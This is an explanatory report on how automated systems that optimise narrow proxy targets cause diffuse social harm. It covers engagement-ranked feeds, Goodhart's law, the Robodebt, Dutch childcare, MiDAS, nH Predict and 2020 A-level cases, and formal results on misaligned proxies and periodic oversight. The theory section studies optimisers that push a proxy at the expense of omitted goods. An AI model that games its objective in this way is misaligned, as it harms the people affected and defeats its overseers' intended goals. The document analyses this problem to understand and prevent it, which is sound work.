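# Diffuse social harms from machine systems that optimise narrow proxy objectives

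## What proxy objectives and diffuse harms are

Suppose a social media company uses a program to rank posts in its feed, and sets it to maximise the number of replies. People often reply to posts that anger them, so the program moves those posts towards the top. Posts get more replies, and millions of people finish the day slightly more irritated than they otherwise would have.

The number of replies in this example is a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that a system's owner tells it to raise or lower in place of the *intended goal*, which is what the owner cares about. Here the intended goal may be a feed that people find worth reading. The irritation is a *diffuse harm*, meaning harm spread over so many people, or so long a time, that no single event or case reveals its size or cause. An owner who checks only the number of replies will not see a harm that this number leaves out,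 and when the harm is diffuse, the people who suffer it may not notice it either.

Real feed algorithms, the programs that choose and order the posts a user sees, add up several kinds of *engagement*, such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. X, formerly Twitter, gives a predicted reply about ten times the weight of a predicted like, according to Social Media Today. Still, the example is plausible. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the posts that Twitter's engagement ranking chose for 806 users with the most recent posts from accounts they followed. The ranked posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of spread), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. Twitter's ranking combined many kinds of engagement, so the result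 does not isolate the effect of replies.

### Why institutions use proxies

To optimise a quantity is to choose the option that makes it highest or lowest. After Twitter published its ranking formula in 2023, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, described how a feed does this in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. For each post a user might see, trained models estimate the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The program multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, adds the results and ranks the posts by their totals, highest first. Predicted complaints, such as a tap on "not interested", lower the total. Whether the user will be glad to have read a post affects its ranking only to the extent that these recorded actions reflect it.

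A company probably could not run a large feed without some number of this kind. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* gives a figure of roughly 400 million new posts a day on Twitter, of which a user reads a few hundred. The company can use a predicted probability to choose which post to show a particular person now, but a general aim such as keeping people entertained is too vague to settle that choice.

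In other settings the intended goal is slow or costly to measure, or people disagree about what it means. A school authority would have to wait many years to learn what a teacher did for a class, and parents would still disagree about what counts as good teaching, so the authority uses test scores. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, lists this example along with the use of clicks to measure what people like and arrests to measure crime, and adds that short-term quantities are much easier to measure than long-term ones.

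Thomas also describes a medical case in which the substitution was easy to miss. Researchers looked for the entries in patients' records that best predicted a stroke. Among the strongest were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a risk factor. The records identified strokes only through billing codes, which appear only after someone has gone to a doctor and had the necessary tests, so the model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care. The billing code was the *training label*, the recorded outcome that developers train a system to predict, and in this case it was itself a proxy.

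On feeds, the gap is between what people do and their *stated preferences*, which are what they say they want when asked. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a study of 715 American users' feeds, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) describe engagement as at best an indirect proxy for users' stated values.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known warning about such substitutions comes from a 1975 article on UK monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart. Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity may have been genuine. It depended on the institutions in place when someone collected the data, and a policy built on it can disturb those conditions. The wording most people now quote,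 "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities.

Campbell's law is about as old and goes further. The American psychologist Donald Campbell set it out in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), after an earlier version went to a conference in Hungary in 1974. The law is that the more officials rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to track. Campbell took one example from Soviet planning, in which a nail factory makes its largest nails if judged by weight and its smallest if judged by the number of items. Another came from American police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by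 confessing to more unsolved burglaries, quite possibly including some he had not committed.

That last example shows why the second half of Campbell's law matters more for a study of harm. If a measure merely stops being informative, the loss falls mainly on whoever relied on it, but if it changes how the police and the courts behave, it harms other people.

People can produce the effect that both laws describe without computers. Wells Fargo, an American bank, treated the number of products sold to each customer as a sign of lasting relationships and pressed its staff to raise it. According to Thomas, this led to 3.5 million fraudulent accounts being opened without customers' consent. Software extends the same practice to more decisions. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023) identifies consumer credit and corporate default prediction as areas where Goodhart's law directly affects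 the use of machine learning to allocate resources.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four mechanisms:

- **Regressional.** Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. The posts with the most replies will include some excellent ones and some that merely started a quarrel.
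- **Extremal.** A relationship that held over the ordinary range can fail at extreme values, where nobody had observed it.
- **Causal.** Acting on the measure may leave the goal untouched, as when a teacher alters the marks.
- **Adversarial.** Other people adapt to the measure for ends of their own.

The adversarial mechanism is familiar from social media, where posters who want traffic write to provoke. The habit is common enough that Oxford University Press named "rage bait" its 2025 word of the year (Associated Press, *Oxford University Press names 'rage bait' as 2025 word of the year*, 2025). Manheim and Garrabrant add that Goodhart effects matter more when a proxy is optimised more powerfully, which is why they think the problem is especially important for AI.

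A proxy does not necessarily do damage. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a correlation between proxy and goal in past data does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the goal, but how badly the two diverge depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment. In the formal results that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews, optimising a proxy harder can stay useful, become useless or turn harmful.

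### Two forms of diffuse harm

Goodhart's law helps to explain how a system can hit its target and miss the goal. Whether anyone notices is a separate matter, and it turns on how the damage falls. A harm is diffuse if it passes three tests:

1. The effect on each person is small, or the people who suffer a large effect are scattered.
2. The harm reaches many people or builds up over a long time.
3. No single event reveals it.

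Lead in food passes all three tests. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, uses it as a precedent for harm from algorithms. A single meal can contain too little lead for the eater to notice, yet such amounts can slowly cause mental health problems in a population. The United States controls lead through food testing because consumers cannot detect it themselves.

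Two quite different patterns can pass the first test, and two invented examples show how each can occur even when the system meets its target.

*A slight effect on almost everyone.* A feed has 50 million daily users, and its owner wants replies to rise by 5 per cent. A new ranking raises them by 6 per cent. It also draws each user into two minutes a day of argument that the user would rather have skipped. No one complains about two minutes. Across all users, though, that is 100 million minutes a day, or about 608 million hours a year, roughly what 340,000 people work in a year of full-time employment. (The total assumes that one person's two minutes can simply be added to another's, which a reader may want to dispute.)

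A diffuse harm can severely affect individuals who are scattered across a population. A benefits agency tells a program to recover $300 million in overpayments. The program sends 400,000 demands averaging $900, everyone pays, and the agency collects $360 million. Three per cent of the demands are wrong, so 12,000 people have each paid about $900 that they did not owe, and may have missed the rent to do it. They live in different towns and do not know one another. The agency's total does not distinguish their $10.8 million from the money that people owed. Without it, the agency would still have passed its target, with $349.2 million.

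The two lost minutes are too small to notice in any one person's day and would show up, if at all, in an average over a great many people. An average hides the harm from the wrongful debts, however, because the loss comes to $27 each when spread over all 400,000 recipients. Any one of the 12,000 cases would look alarming to a person who examined it, but taken alone it would also look like an ordinary clerical mistake.

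*AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) describes a real case of scattered harm. After the US government adopted ID.me, a facial identification service, for unemployment benefits, the software failed to recognise a claimant named Bill Baine. The app offered him a virtual appointment instead, but the waiting time stayed at 2 hours and 47 minutes for weeks. Baine went months without benefits, until a journalist suggested that his internet connection might be at fault and that a library computer in another town might work. The number of people receiving benefits fell by 40 per cent in the three weeks after ID.me arrived. Some of those who dropped out were presumably fraudsters. It is unclear how many were people like Baine, and the fall in the caseload does not distinguish between the two groups.

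### Individual, collective and societal harm

Diffuseness describes how a harm is distributed. Lawyers also ask whose interest a harm damages, and the most useful scheme for this is in Smuha's *Beyond the individual* (2021). Smuha treats harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishes three kinds by who holds the interest. A facial recognition system that discriminates against a person of colour does *individual* harm. *Collective* harm is the sum of such harms to everyone the system discriminates against, who may be strangers to each other. *Societal* harm is damage to an interest that everybody shares, including people the system never touches. Smuha's examples are the interests in democracy, the rule of law and living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

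Under this scheme, the minutes lost in the invented feed are a collective harm. The wrongful debts are individual and collective harms, and arguably a societal one too, since everyone has a stake in a state that demands only what the law allows. Critch and Russell use a similar phrase more loosely, calling harm to individuals "societal-scale" once it is sufficiently widespread. By that standard, both examples could qualify solely because of how many people they affect.

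Smuha's main concern is that European law relies largely on individuals to bring complaints, but they often will not. Some never learn that a system has harmed them, or cannot prove it, which Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem. For others the harm is too small to justify a challenge, which is the threshold problem. Still others have consented to the practice in exchange for some perceived gain. The design of the invented feed makes the threshold problem almost unavoidable. The debt program is more likely to create a knowledge gap, because a person who receives an official demand may well assume that the agency has calculated the debt correctly. Five years after Smuha's article, *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, still finds that the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems fall outside EU rules built around technical risks, illegal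 content and individual harm.

Thomas and Bartolo, drawing on Smuha, compare these harms to pollution. A chemical plant releases waste into the air once a week. Many neighbours do not know they are breathing it, and one who develops asthma cannot easily trace it to the plant, because asthma has other causes. Each release may do little harm even though the total harm is large. The comparison fits the structure of the problem well, and it explains why Smuha looks to environmental law, which lets people challenge some decisions without first proving that they have suffered personally. It fits less well on measurement, because inspectors can sample air, whereas damage to something like the rule of law is, as Smuha concedes, much harder to quantify.

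### Violence, misuse and accidents

Diffuse harm can be severe. Lead poisoning is a bodily injury, and months without income can ruin someone. Diffuse harm differs from physical violence in that an assault has a time, a place and usually a witness, so people don't need statistics to know it happened.

Deliberate misuse differs in intent. Critch and Russell sort AI risks by who is accountable and what they meant to do, and they separate criminal and military uses from cases in which a well-meant product turns out worse than its makers expected. They illustrate the latter with a fictional email assistant that suggests replies and learns from whether users send them. Users send more of its suggestions when it has made them nervous about the other person, so it gradually teaches a large part of the population to be guarded and easily offended. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a system's outputs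 change the data from which it later learns. It takes years for everyone to notice the change, and the makers wish they had asked people how they felt about their email as well as recording how much they used the product. A further category, "willful indifference", covers companies that allow widespread harm as a side effect of profit. Such a company is more to blame than the makers of the email assistant, but its users may find the harm just as hard to see.

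One-off accidents fail the third test. Smuha contrasts the slow, intangible effects of AI on society with an oil leak or a burning forest. The "flash crash" of 2010 is harder to classify, because trading programs from many companies caused it together and no one in particular was responsible. But the harm was not diffuse, since the crash wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, and people saw it and reversed the damage.

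A system that causes diffuse harm may also do considerable good, often for the same people. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users liked political posts selected by the engagement ranking less than those in the chronological feed, but liked the ranking's overall selection slightly more. The program that invented debts also recovered $349.2 million that people did owe. A study that measures only the diffuse harm caused by a proxy objective therefore cannot show whether people would be better off without the system.

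## Official inquiries and court records: benefits, health insurance and exam grades

In five cases, inquiries, auditors or courts have examined a system that pursued a countable target. One of these systems, in Australia, closely resembles the invented debt program in the previous section, which beat its target while billing 12,000 people for money they did not owe. The records are unusually detailed because a judge or commission can compel officials to testify and hand over internal papers. The main facts are established or admitted in the four public-sector cases. The fifth case concerns an American health insurer, and much of the public evidence consists of allegations in a lawsuit.

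### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services designed to recover welfare overpayments. The intended goal was to recover what people actually owed, but the measurable target was money. According to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Minister for Social Services put the scheme forward as a budget measure in 2015, and the government entered the expected recoveries in its budget as savings.

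The department had each person's reported earnings for every fortnight on benefits, and it obtained their pay for the whole year from the tax office. The program spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the person's reports. Where the average was higher, it treated the difference as income the person had failed to declare.

A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lose the job, and then claim benefits for 13 fortnights while truthfully reporting no income. The program divides the year's pay of A$26,000 by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to each fortnight, which produces A$13,000 of supposedly undeclared income during the benefit period. If, for simplicity, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, an income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the program would issue a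 demand for A$5,850 to a person who owes nothing.

Averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher at the Australian National University, wrote in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to do so, especially students, whose academic year straddles two tax years. Searching for hidden earnings by looking for large gaps between average and reported income is an example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The search finds people who hid their earnings, but it also finds people with irregular work, which is common among people on benefits.

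The department then left recipients to prove that the average was wrong. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) by APRA, the Australian financial regulator, so a person who received a letter in 2016 might need payslips from six years earlier. If the person could not find them, or never saw the letter, the average stood. A false debt counted towards the savings target until somebody disproved it.

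Between July 2015 and November 2019 the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a first settlement in 2021, he found that the government had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 people. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

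The scheme ran for more than four years, despite heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging when people challenged their debts, but the department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so each decision cancelled one person's debt and left the method in place. A test case in the Federal Court ended the scheme. In November 2019 the government conceded that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, and it announced that it would stop raising debts based on income averaging alone.

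The royal commission, led by the former Queensland chief justice Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Holmes found Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The commission's evidence led to a second settlement, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. It gives A$475 million to about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each, and brings the government's total costs from the affair to more than A$2.4 billion (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). In September parliament passed a bill to exempt the compensation from tax and exclude it from benefit income tests (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026; AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

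### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. After a much-publicised fraud by organised gangs in 2013, politicians wanted the tax office, which administered the allowance, to catch more cheats. According to a 2021 Amnesty International report, the tax office was expected to recover enough money from suspected fraudsters to pay for the extra checks. As in Australia, the measurable target was therefore the amount of money recovered, rather than whether the right parents received the right allowance.

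In 2013 the Dutch tax office developed a risk classification model that scored applications for the childcare and housing allowances and sent those it rated riskiest to staff for checking. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory.

What happened next depended mostly on staff, who could stop an allowance while they investigated and demand a large set of documents. The tax office also read the law as all or nothing, so if a parent had received €10,000 and could not prove they had paid a few hundred euros towards the childcare bill, it could reclaim the whole €10,000. The practices that the state now accepts as evidence of bias include stopping the allowance without looking at the individual case, failing to ask for a missing document, and refusing or cutting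 the allowance over the slightest irregularity (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026).

The sums demanded could be ruinous. Michiel van Nispen, who chaired a parliamentary inquiry into the government's treatment of suspected fraud, quoted a mother, Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, who had received a letter demanding €125,000 (van Nispen, *Speech Michiel van Nispen*, 2024). By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for redress and the state had recognised 43,753 as victims, with an average award of about €40,400 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026).

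The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017. The harm had been building up for years by the time the wider practice became known in 2018, largely through journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and a few persistent members of parliament. A parliamentary committee took evidence under oath and reported in December 2020. Its chair, Chris van Dam, said in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* (2020) that ministers and senior officials had had several chances to prevent, reduce or repair the damage. The government resigned the following month.

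Counting the victims proved harder than exposing the practice. The government at first expected a few thousand, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). About 14,740 of the parents it eventually recognised, a third of the total, had failed a quick first check and qualified only after a caseworker reviewed their records year by year and heard their account. The government may also have recognised too many parents. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026, citing seven people close to the compensation programme and internal documents, that at least 20,000 recognised parents were not victims. Many had qualified because the tax office seemed to have stopped their allowance without a warning letter, but its mailing records showed that it had sent one.

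Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge of the programme, rejected the report as incorrect and incomplete. Palmen said the records show that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent answered it. Palmen also declined to repeat the reviews, which would be the only way to find out, so the public may never learn whether NRC is right. If it is, the number of victims is nearer 24,000 than 44,000.

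Redress has been slow and expensive. The state had spent about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025 and set aside €11.6 billion in all. Judges had set the compensation agency 17,937 deadlines for deciding individual cases, and it had missed 14,083 of them, according to the government's answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). In September 2026 Palmen warned that the programme could miss its target of compensating everyone by the end of 2027. One foundation was closing about 300 claims a month and needed to close at least 675 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026).

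On 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague held that the state was also liable to the children of one mother, because it could have foreseen what eight years of accumulating demands would do to the family (Blik op nieuws, *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*). The court has yet to set damages, and it stressed that the case was exceptional and does not establish liability to every victim's children.

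### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began handling the state's unemployment claims in October 2013. Its countable output was fraud findings, which were lucrative because Michigan could demand the benefits back with interest and add a penalty of up to four times their amount.

MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and flagged mismatches. It could repeat the Australian error on a smaller scale by spreading a person's quarterly pay evenly over every week of the quarter, including weeks when the person was out of work. The agency then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account that people stopped checking once they had found a job. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, the program could issue a finding of fraud without any staff reviewing the case. The agency went on to seize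 tax refunds and take money from wages.

The agency later reviewed its findings from the first two years. Of 40,195 that the computer had made alone, 85 per cent were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part, 44 per cent were wrong. Together that comes to roughly 44,000 false accusations of fraud. (The better-known error rate of 93 per cent comes from an earlier review of 22,427 computer-made findings.)

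Lawyers for claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, about 18 months after the launch, and the agency stopped making fully automatic findings later that year. The state's auditor general published critical reports in 2016. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, which here meant proper notice and a chance to respond before the state took their money. A $20 million settlement followed, and a Michigan court gave it final approval in January 2024.

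### nH Predict and the UnitedHealth lawsuit

Older Americans who leave hospital after a fall or a stroke often need weeks in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. Many have a Medicare Advantage plan, which is public health insurance run by a private company, and the company decides how many days to cover. A tool called nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay by comparing them with records of millions of earlier patients. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, bought the tool's developer, naviHealth, in 2020.

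The target here was the number of days a patient stayed. In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, wrote that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the tool's prediction, and later within 1 per cent. Even an accurate prediction would make a poor limit, because patients' needs vary. If patients of a certain kind stay 20 days on average, some will need 12 and others 30, and a company that ends cover at about day 20 will do so while those who need 30 still need care.

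The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, eight months after STAT's first report. They allege that the company let the nH Predict tool override doctors' judgements, that the company reversed about 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appealed. UnitedHealth denies that it used the tool to decide coverage and describes it as a guide for planning care.

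The few patients who appeal may have the strongest cases, so the 90 per cent figure does not show that 90 per cent of all denials were wrong. A US Senate subcommittee provided better evidence of a change in October 2024, when it reported that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this type of care had risen from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The subcommittee could not attribute the whole increase to one tool, and some of the refusals may have been correct.

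In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims, ruling that federal Medicare law displaced them. The families could still argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true or how many patients the practice might have harmed.

### England's 2020 exam grades

When the pandemic closed English schools in March 2020, the government cancelled the summer exams, including the A-levels that decide university places. Ministers told the exams regulator, Ofqual, to award grades anyway and to keep the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years. That spread was the measurable target, while the intended goal was to give each student the grade they would probably have earned.

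Teachers sent in a predicted grade for every student and ranked the students in each subject. For all but small classes, Ofqual's model used only the ranking. It worked out what share of a school's students should receive each grade with a formula that amounts to

share this year = C + r(q − p)

where C is the share of the school's recent students who received that grade, q is the share to be expected of this year's students given their results in earlier exams, p is the same expectation for the recent students, and r is the fraction of this year's students whose earlier results were on file. Suppose 10 per cent of a school's past students received the top grade, q is 24 per cent, p is 20 per cent and every student's results are on file. The formula gives 14 per cent, or about three students in a class of 20, and these would be the three at the top of the teacher's list. If nobody at the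 school had recently received the top grade and this year's class was no stronger on paper, the formula gave zero, and the best student in the class could not get the top grade however good he or she was.

For very small classes, Ofqual used the teachers' predictions, which were usually more generous than the algorithm's grades. Private schools had more such classes, so their students benefited from the exception more often.

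When students received their results on 13 August 2020, about 39 per cent of A-level grades in England, some 280,000, were lower than teachers had predicted. Some of these reductions were justified, because teachers had been optimistic overall. After the government switched to teachers' predictions, about 38 per cent of grades were A or A*, up from 25 per cent the year before. The students never sat the exams, so it is impossible to know which of them the model marked down wrongly.

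Students protested in the streets and prepared legal challenges, and on 17 August, after four days, ministers abandoned the model and let every student keep the better of the two grades. By then, some students had already lost a university place. The reversal came before a court could rule, so the case did not produce a judgment or a compensation scheme like those in Australia and the Netherlands.

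### How long each system ran before exposure

| System | Launch | First wide publicity | End of the practice | Route of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | About 17 months | 4 years 4 months | Public complaints, then a test case |
| Dutch risk model | 2013 | About 5 years | About 7 years | Ombudsman, journalists, members of parliament |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | About 18 months | About 2 years | Federal lawsuit, then state reviews |
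| nH Predict | 2020 (purchase by UnitedHealth) | About 3 years | Use disputed | Journalists, then a lawsuit |
| England's grades | 13 August 2020 | Same day | 4 days | Student protest |

The English exam case barely counts as diffuse under the previous section's third test. Hundreds of thousands of people received their results on the same morning, knew which grades their universities required and could compare results with classmates. In the benefits cases, the letters arrived over several years, and each recipient had good reason to wonder whether they had made a mistake. A false debt or an accusation of fraud is at least as serious as a lower grade, so severity does not explain why the harm was more diffuse in the benefits cases.

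### Was policy at fault, or the machines?

One could object that these cases show bad government. Robodebt's central step is a division that a clerk could do by hand. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule was how officials interpreted the law, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that interpretation until 2019. English ministers chose the target for Ofqual's model. In each of the public-sector cases, people decided what to count, and in Australia and the Netherlands they continued after being told that it was doing harm.

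Officials ignored warnings in all three countries. In Australia, government lawyers advised in 2014, before Robodebt began, that the proposed income averaging would be unlawful. Whiteford warned about it again in 2017, and recalled thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that" (ANU Reporter, *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*). In the Netherlands, Sandra Palmen, a tax office lawyer who now runs the compensation programme, concluded in a 2017 memo that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Managers set the memo aside. In England, a parliamentary committee raised doubts about the fairness of the grading system a month before the results.

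Holmes began the royal commission expecting to find out how "such a patently unreliable methodology" could enter a government scheme, and was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). The Dutch committee blamed the cabinet, parliament, two ministries, the courts and the tax office, and described an overheated political demand for action against fraud (Nextens). Neither account describes a machine that found a harmful strategy by itself. Only two of the five systems, the Dutch risk model and nH Predict, learned from data about past cases, and in both a person could in principle overrule the result. The five cases are therefore weak evidence about what a capable learning system does with a badly chosen goal.

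These cases are better evidence about what happens when an institution already pursuing a numerical target starts using software. One effect was an increase in scale. Before Robodebt, staff at the Australian department individually investigated about 20,000 income discrepancies a year. At the scheme's height, the department sent about 20,000 letters a week. Officials had sometimes averaged incomes before, usually when other evidence was missing, but having a person handle each case limited how many mistakes they could make.

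In Michigan, the error rate was 44 per cent with staff involved and 85 per cent without. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is only a rough measure of the effect of human review. Automation seems to have made the process much faster and considerably worse. But even the lower error rate is terrible, and it suggests that much of the fault lay in the rules and the questionnaire, which staff and software shared.

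Automation also shifted the work of establishing the facts onto recipients. In all three benefits systems, failing to reply could count against them. An Australian who did not reply received a debt based on averaged income, a Michigan claimant could receive a finding of fraud, and a Dutch parent could lose the allowance. Agencies can do this without computers, and Dutch staff did much of it by letter, but with software an extra demand costs almost nothing to send. Answering it may take the recipient days of searching for old payslips. An agency judged by the debts it raises has little reason to stop, because people who give up count as successes.

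The automated systems' errors were easier to find and correct than the manual system's, and in that respect they did less lasting damage. Because Robodebt applied the same formula to everyone, the Australian government could search its files in 2020 for debts based on averages and refund about 470,000 of them. Michigan could review more than 60,000 fraud findings. The Dutch tax office had made so many separate judgements that the state had to reconstruct each family's history, and it was still processing claims for further damage eight years after the scandal broke.

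These five cases don't show how often such systems go wrong, because they are included only because somebody exposed them. No one has counted the benefit checks and insurance tools that work tolerably well, or those that fail without attracting a lawsuit. The statistical audits described later in this report are better suited to measuring how often systems fail, since they start from a system's whole output rather than from complaints. Relying on exposed cases also favours one of the two patterns of diffuse harm. All five involve losses large enough that at least some people went to a lawyer or a journalist, or protested in the street. None involves a loss as small as the two minutes a day that the invented feed took from each of its users.

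The times in the table have a similar bias. A system that started in 2013 and is still harming people unnoticed cannot appear there, so the typical delay before exposure could be much longer than in these cases.

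## Theory: when pursuing a proxy makes people worse off

In the public-sector cases, officials often kept pursuing a target despite warnings, so bad judgement could explain much of the damage. Theorists ask more narrowly when raising the proxy will leave people worse off even if the program does exactly what its owner tells it to and the owner means well.

### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several things and a robot that knows about only some of them. An example with two goods illustrates most of the idea. Suppose someone has ten free hours at the weekend and spends x of them watching videos and y with friends, so that x + y = 10. Their welfare is ln x + ln y, so each extra hour of either activity adds less than the hour before. The video service optimises x as its proxy.

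| Hours of video, x (the proxy) | Hours with friends, y | Welfare, ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Moving from (5, 5) to (9, 1) to (9.9, 0.1) raises the proxy from 5 to 9.9, while welfare falls from 3.22 to 2.20 to about −0.01. (Zero has no special meaning on this scale.) But between one hour and five, welfare rises with viewing time. A company that tested its program only in that range could reasonably conclude that it had chosen a sound measure.

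The general model describes the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and makes five assumptions:

1. **People value every attribute.** Welfare U(s) is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
2. **Resources are limited.** A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a floor, bᵢ, below which it cannot fall.
3. **The proxy omits something.** It is continuous and rises with each of J attributes, where J is smaller than L, and ignores the rest.
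4. **The robot never stops early.** It pushes the proxy towards its highest possible value, or upwards for ever if there is no highest value.
5. **Extreme states are impossible or bad.** For every welfare level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, which here means that it does not stretch to infinity in any direction.

The theorem is that, given the first four assumptions, the fifth is necessary and sufficient for the following result. For any welfare level u, however low, any proxy of this kind and any omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that, if the floor b_k lies below B, the robot eventually brings welfare down to u or lower.

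This happens because, as long as an omitted good remains above its floor, the robot can always raise the proxy by taking a little of that good away and using the freed resources to increase something the proxy includes. A better algorithm does not help, because the result depends only on where the optimisation ends up.

Changing the example shows why the last assumption and the floors matter. If the person always keeps three hours for friends, viewing stops at seven hours and welfare at 3.04, which is only slightly below the best possible. If welfare were x + y, so that an hour of video fully replaced an hour with friends, it would stay at 10 whatever the program did. The damage in the table comes from diminishing returns. The tenth hour of video is worth little, and the last hour with friends is worth a great deal. (The example fits the theorem exactly if each good is measured by its logarithm,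 which has no floor.)

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. The designers put only the first two in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. If the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for instance, welfare starts at 16. It can rise to 20, when all four equal 5, but it falls to about 14 as diversity and well-being approach zero. Whichever two attributes the designers choose, welfare ends up below its starting point.

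Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model the welfare of a single "human" and leave combining many people's preferences to later work, so their theorem can explain a loss but not why nobody notices it.

### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to change the proxy at regular intervals. At each check, the owner observes the state of the world and either switches the robot off or gives it a new proxy built from the attributes that currently matter most. They measure how much an attribute matters by its sensitivity, (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), which is roughly the welfare gained per unit of resources spent on it. In the example, the sensitivities are 1/x and 1/y, so the owner should always include the scarcer good in the proxy.

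Suppose the person starts at (2, 8), with a welfare of 2.77, and the program moves one hour a week from friends to video. An owner who checks every week can stop the program at (5, 5), where welfare is 3.22. If the owner first checks after seven weeks, the person is at (9, 1) with a welfare of 2.20, lower than at the start.

The guarantee of improvement therefore requires the robot to change the world only slightly between checks. The robot must also be efficient, meaning that it reduces goods the proxy omits only to increase goods the proxy counts. If it might destroy a great deal of one good for a small gain in another, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

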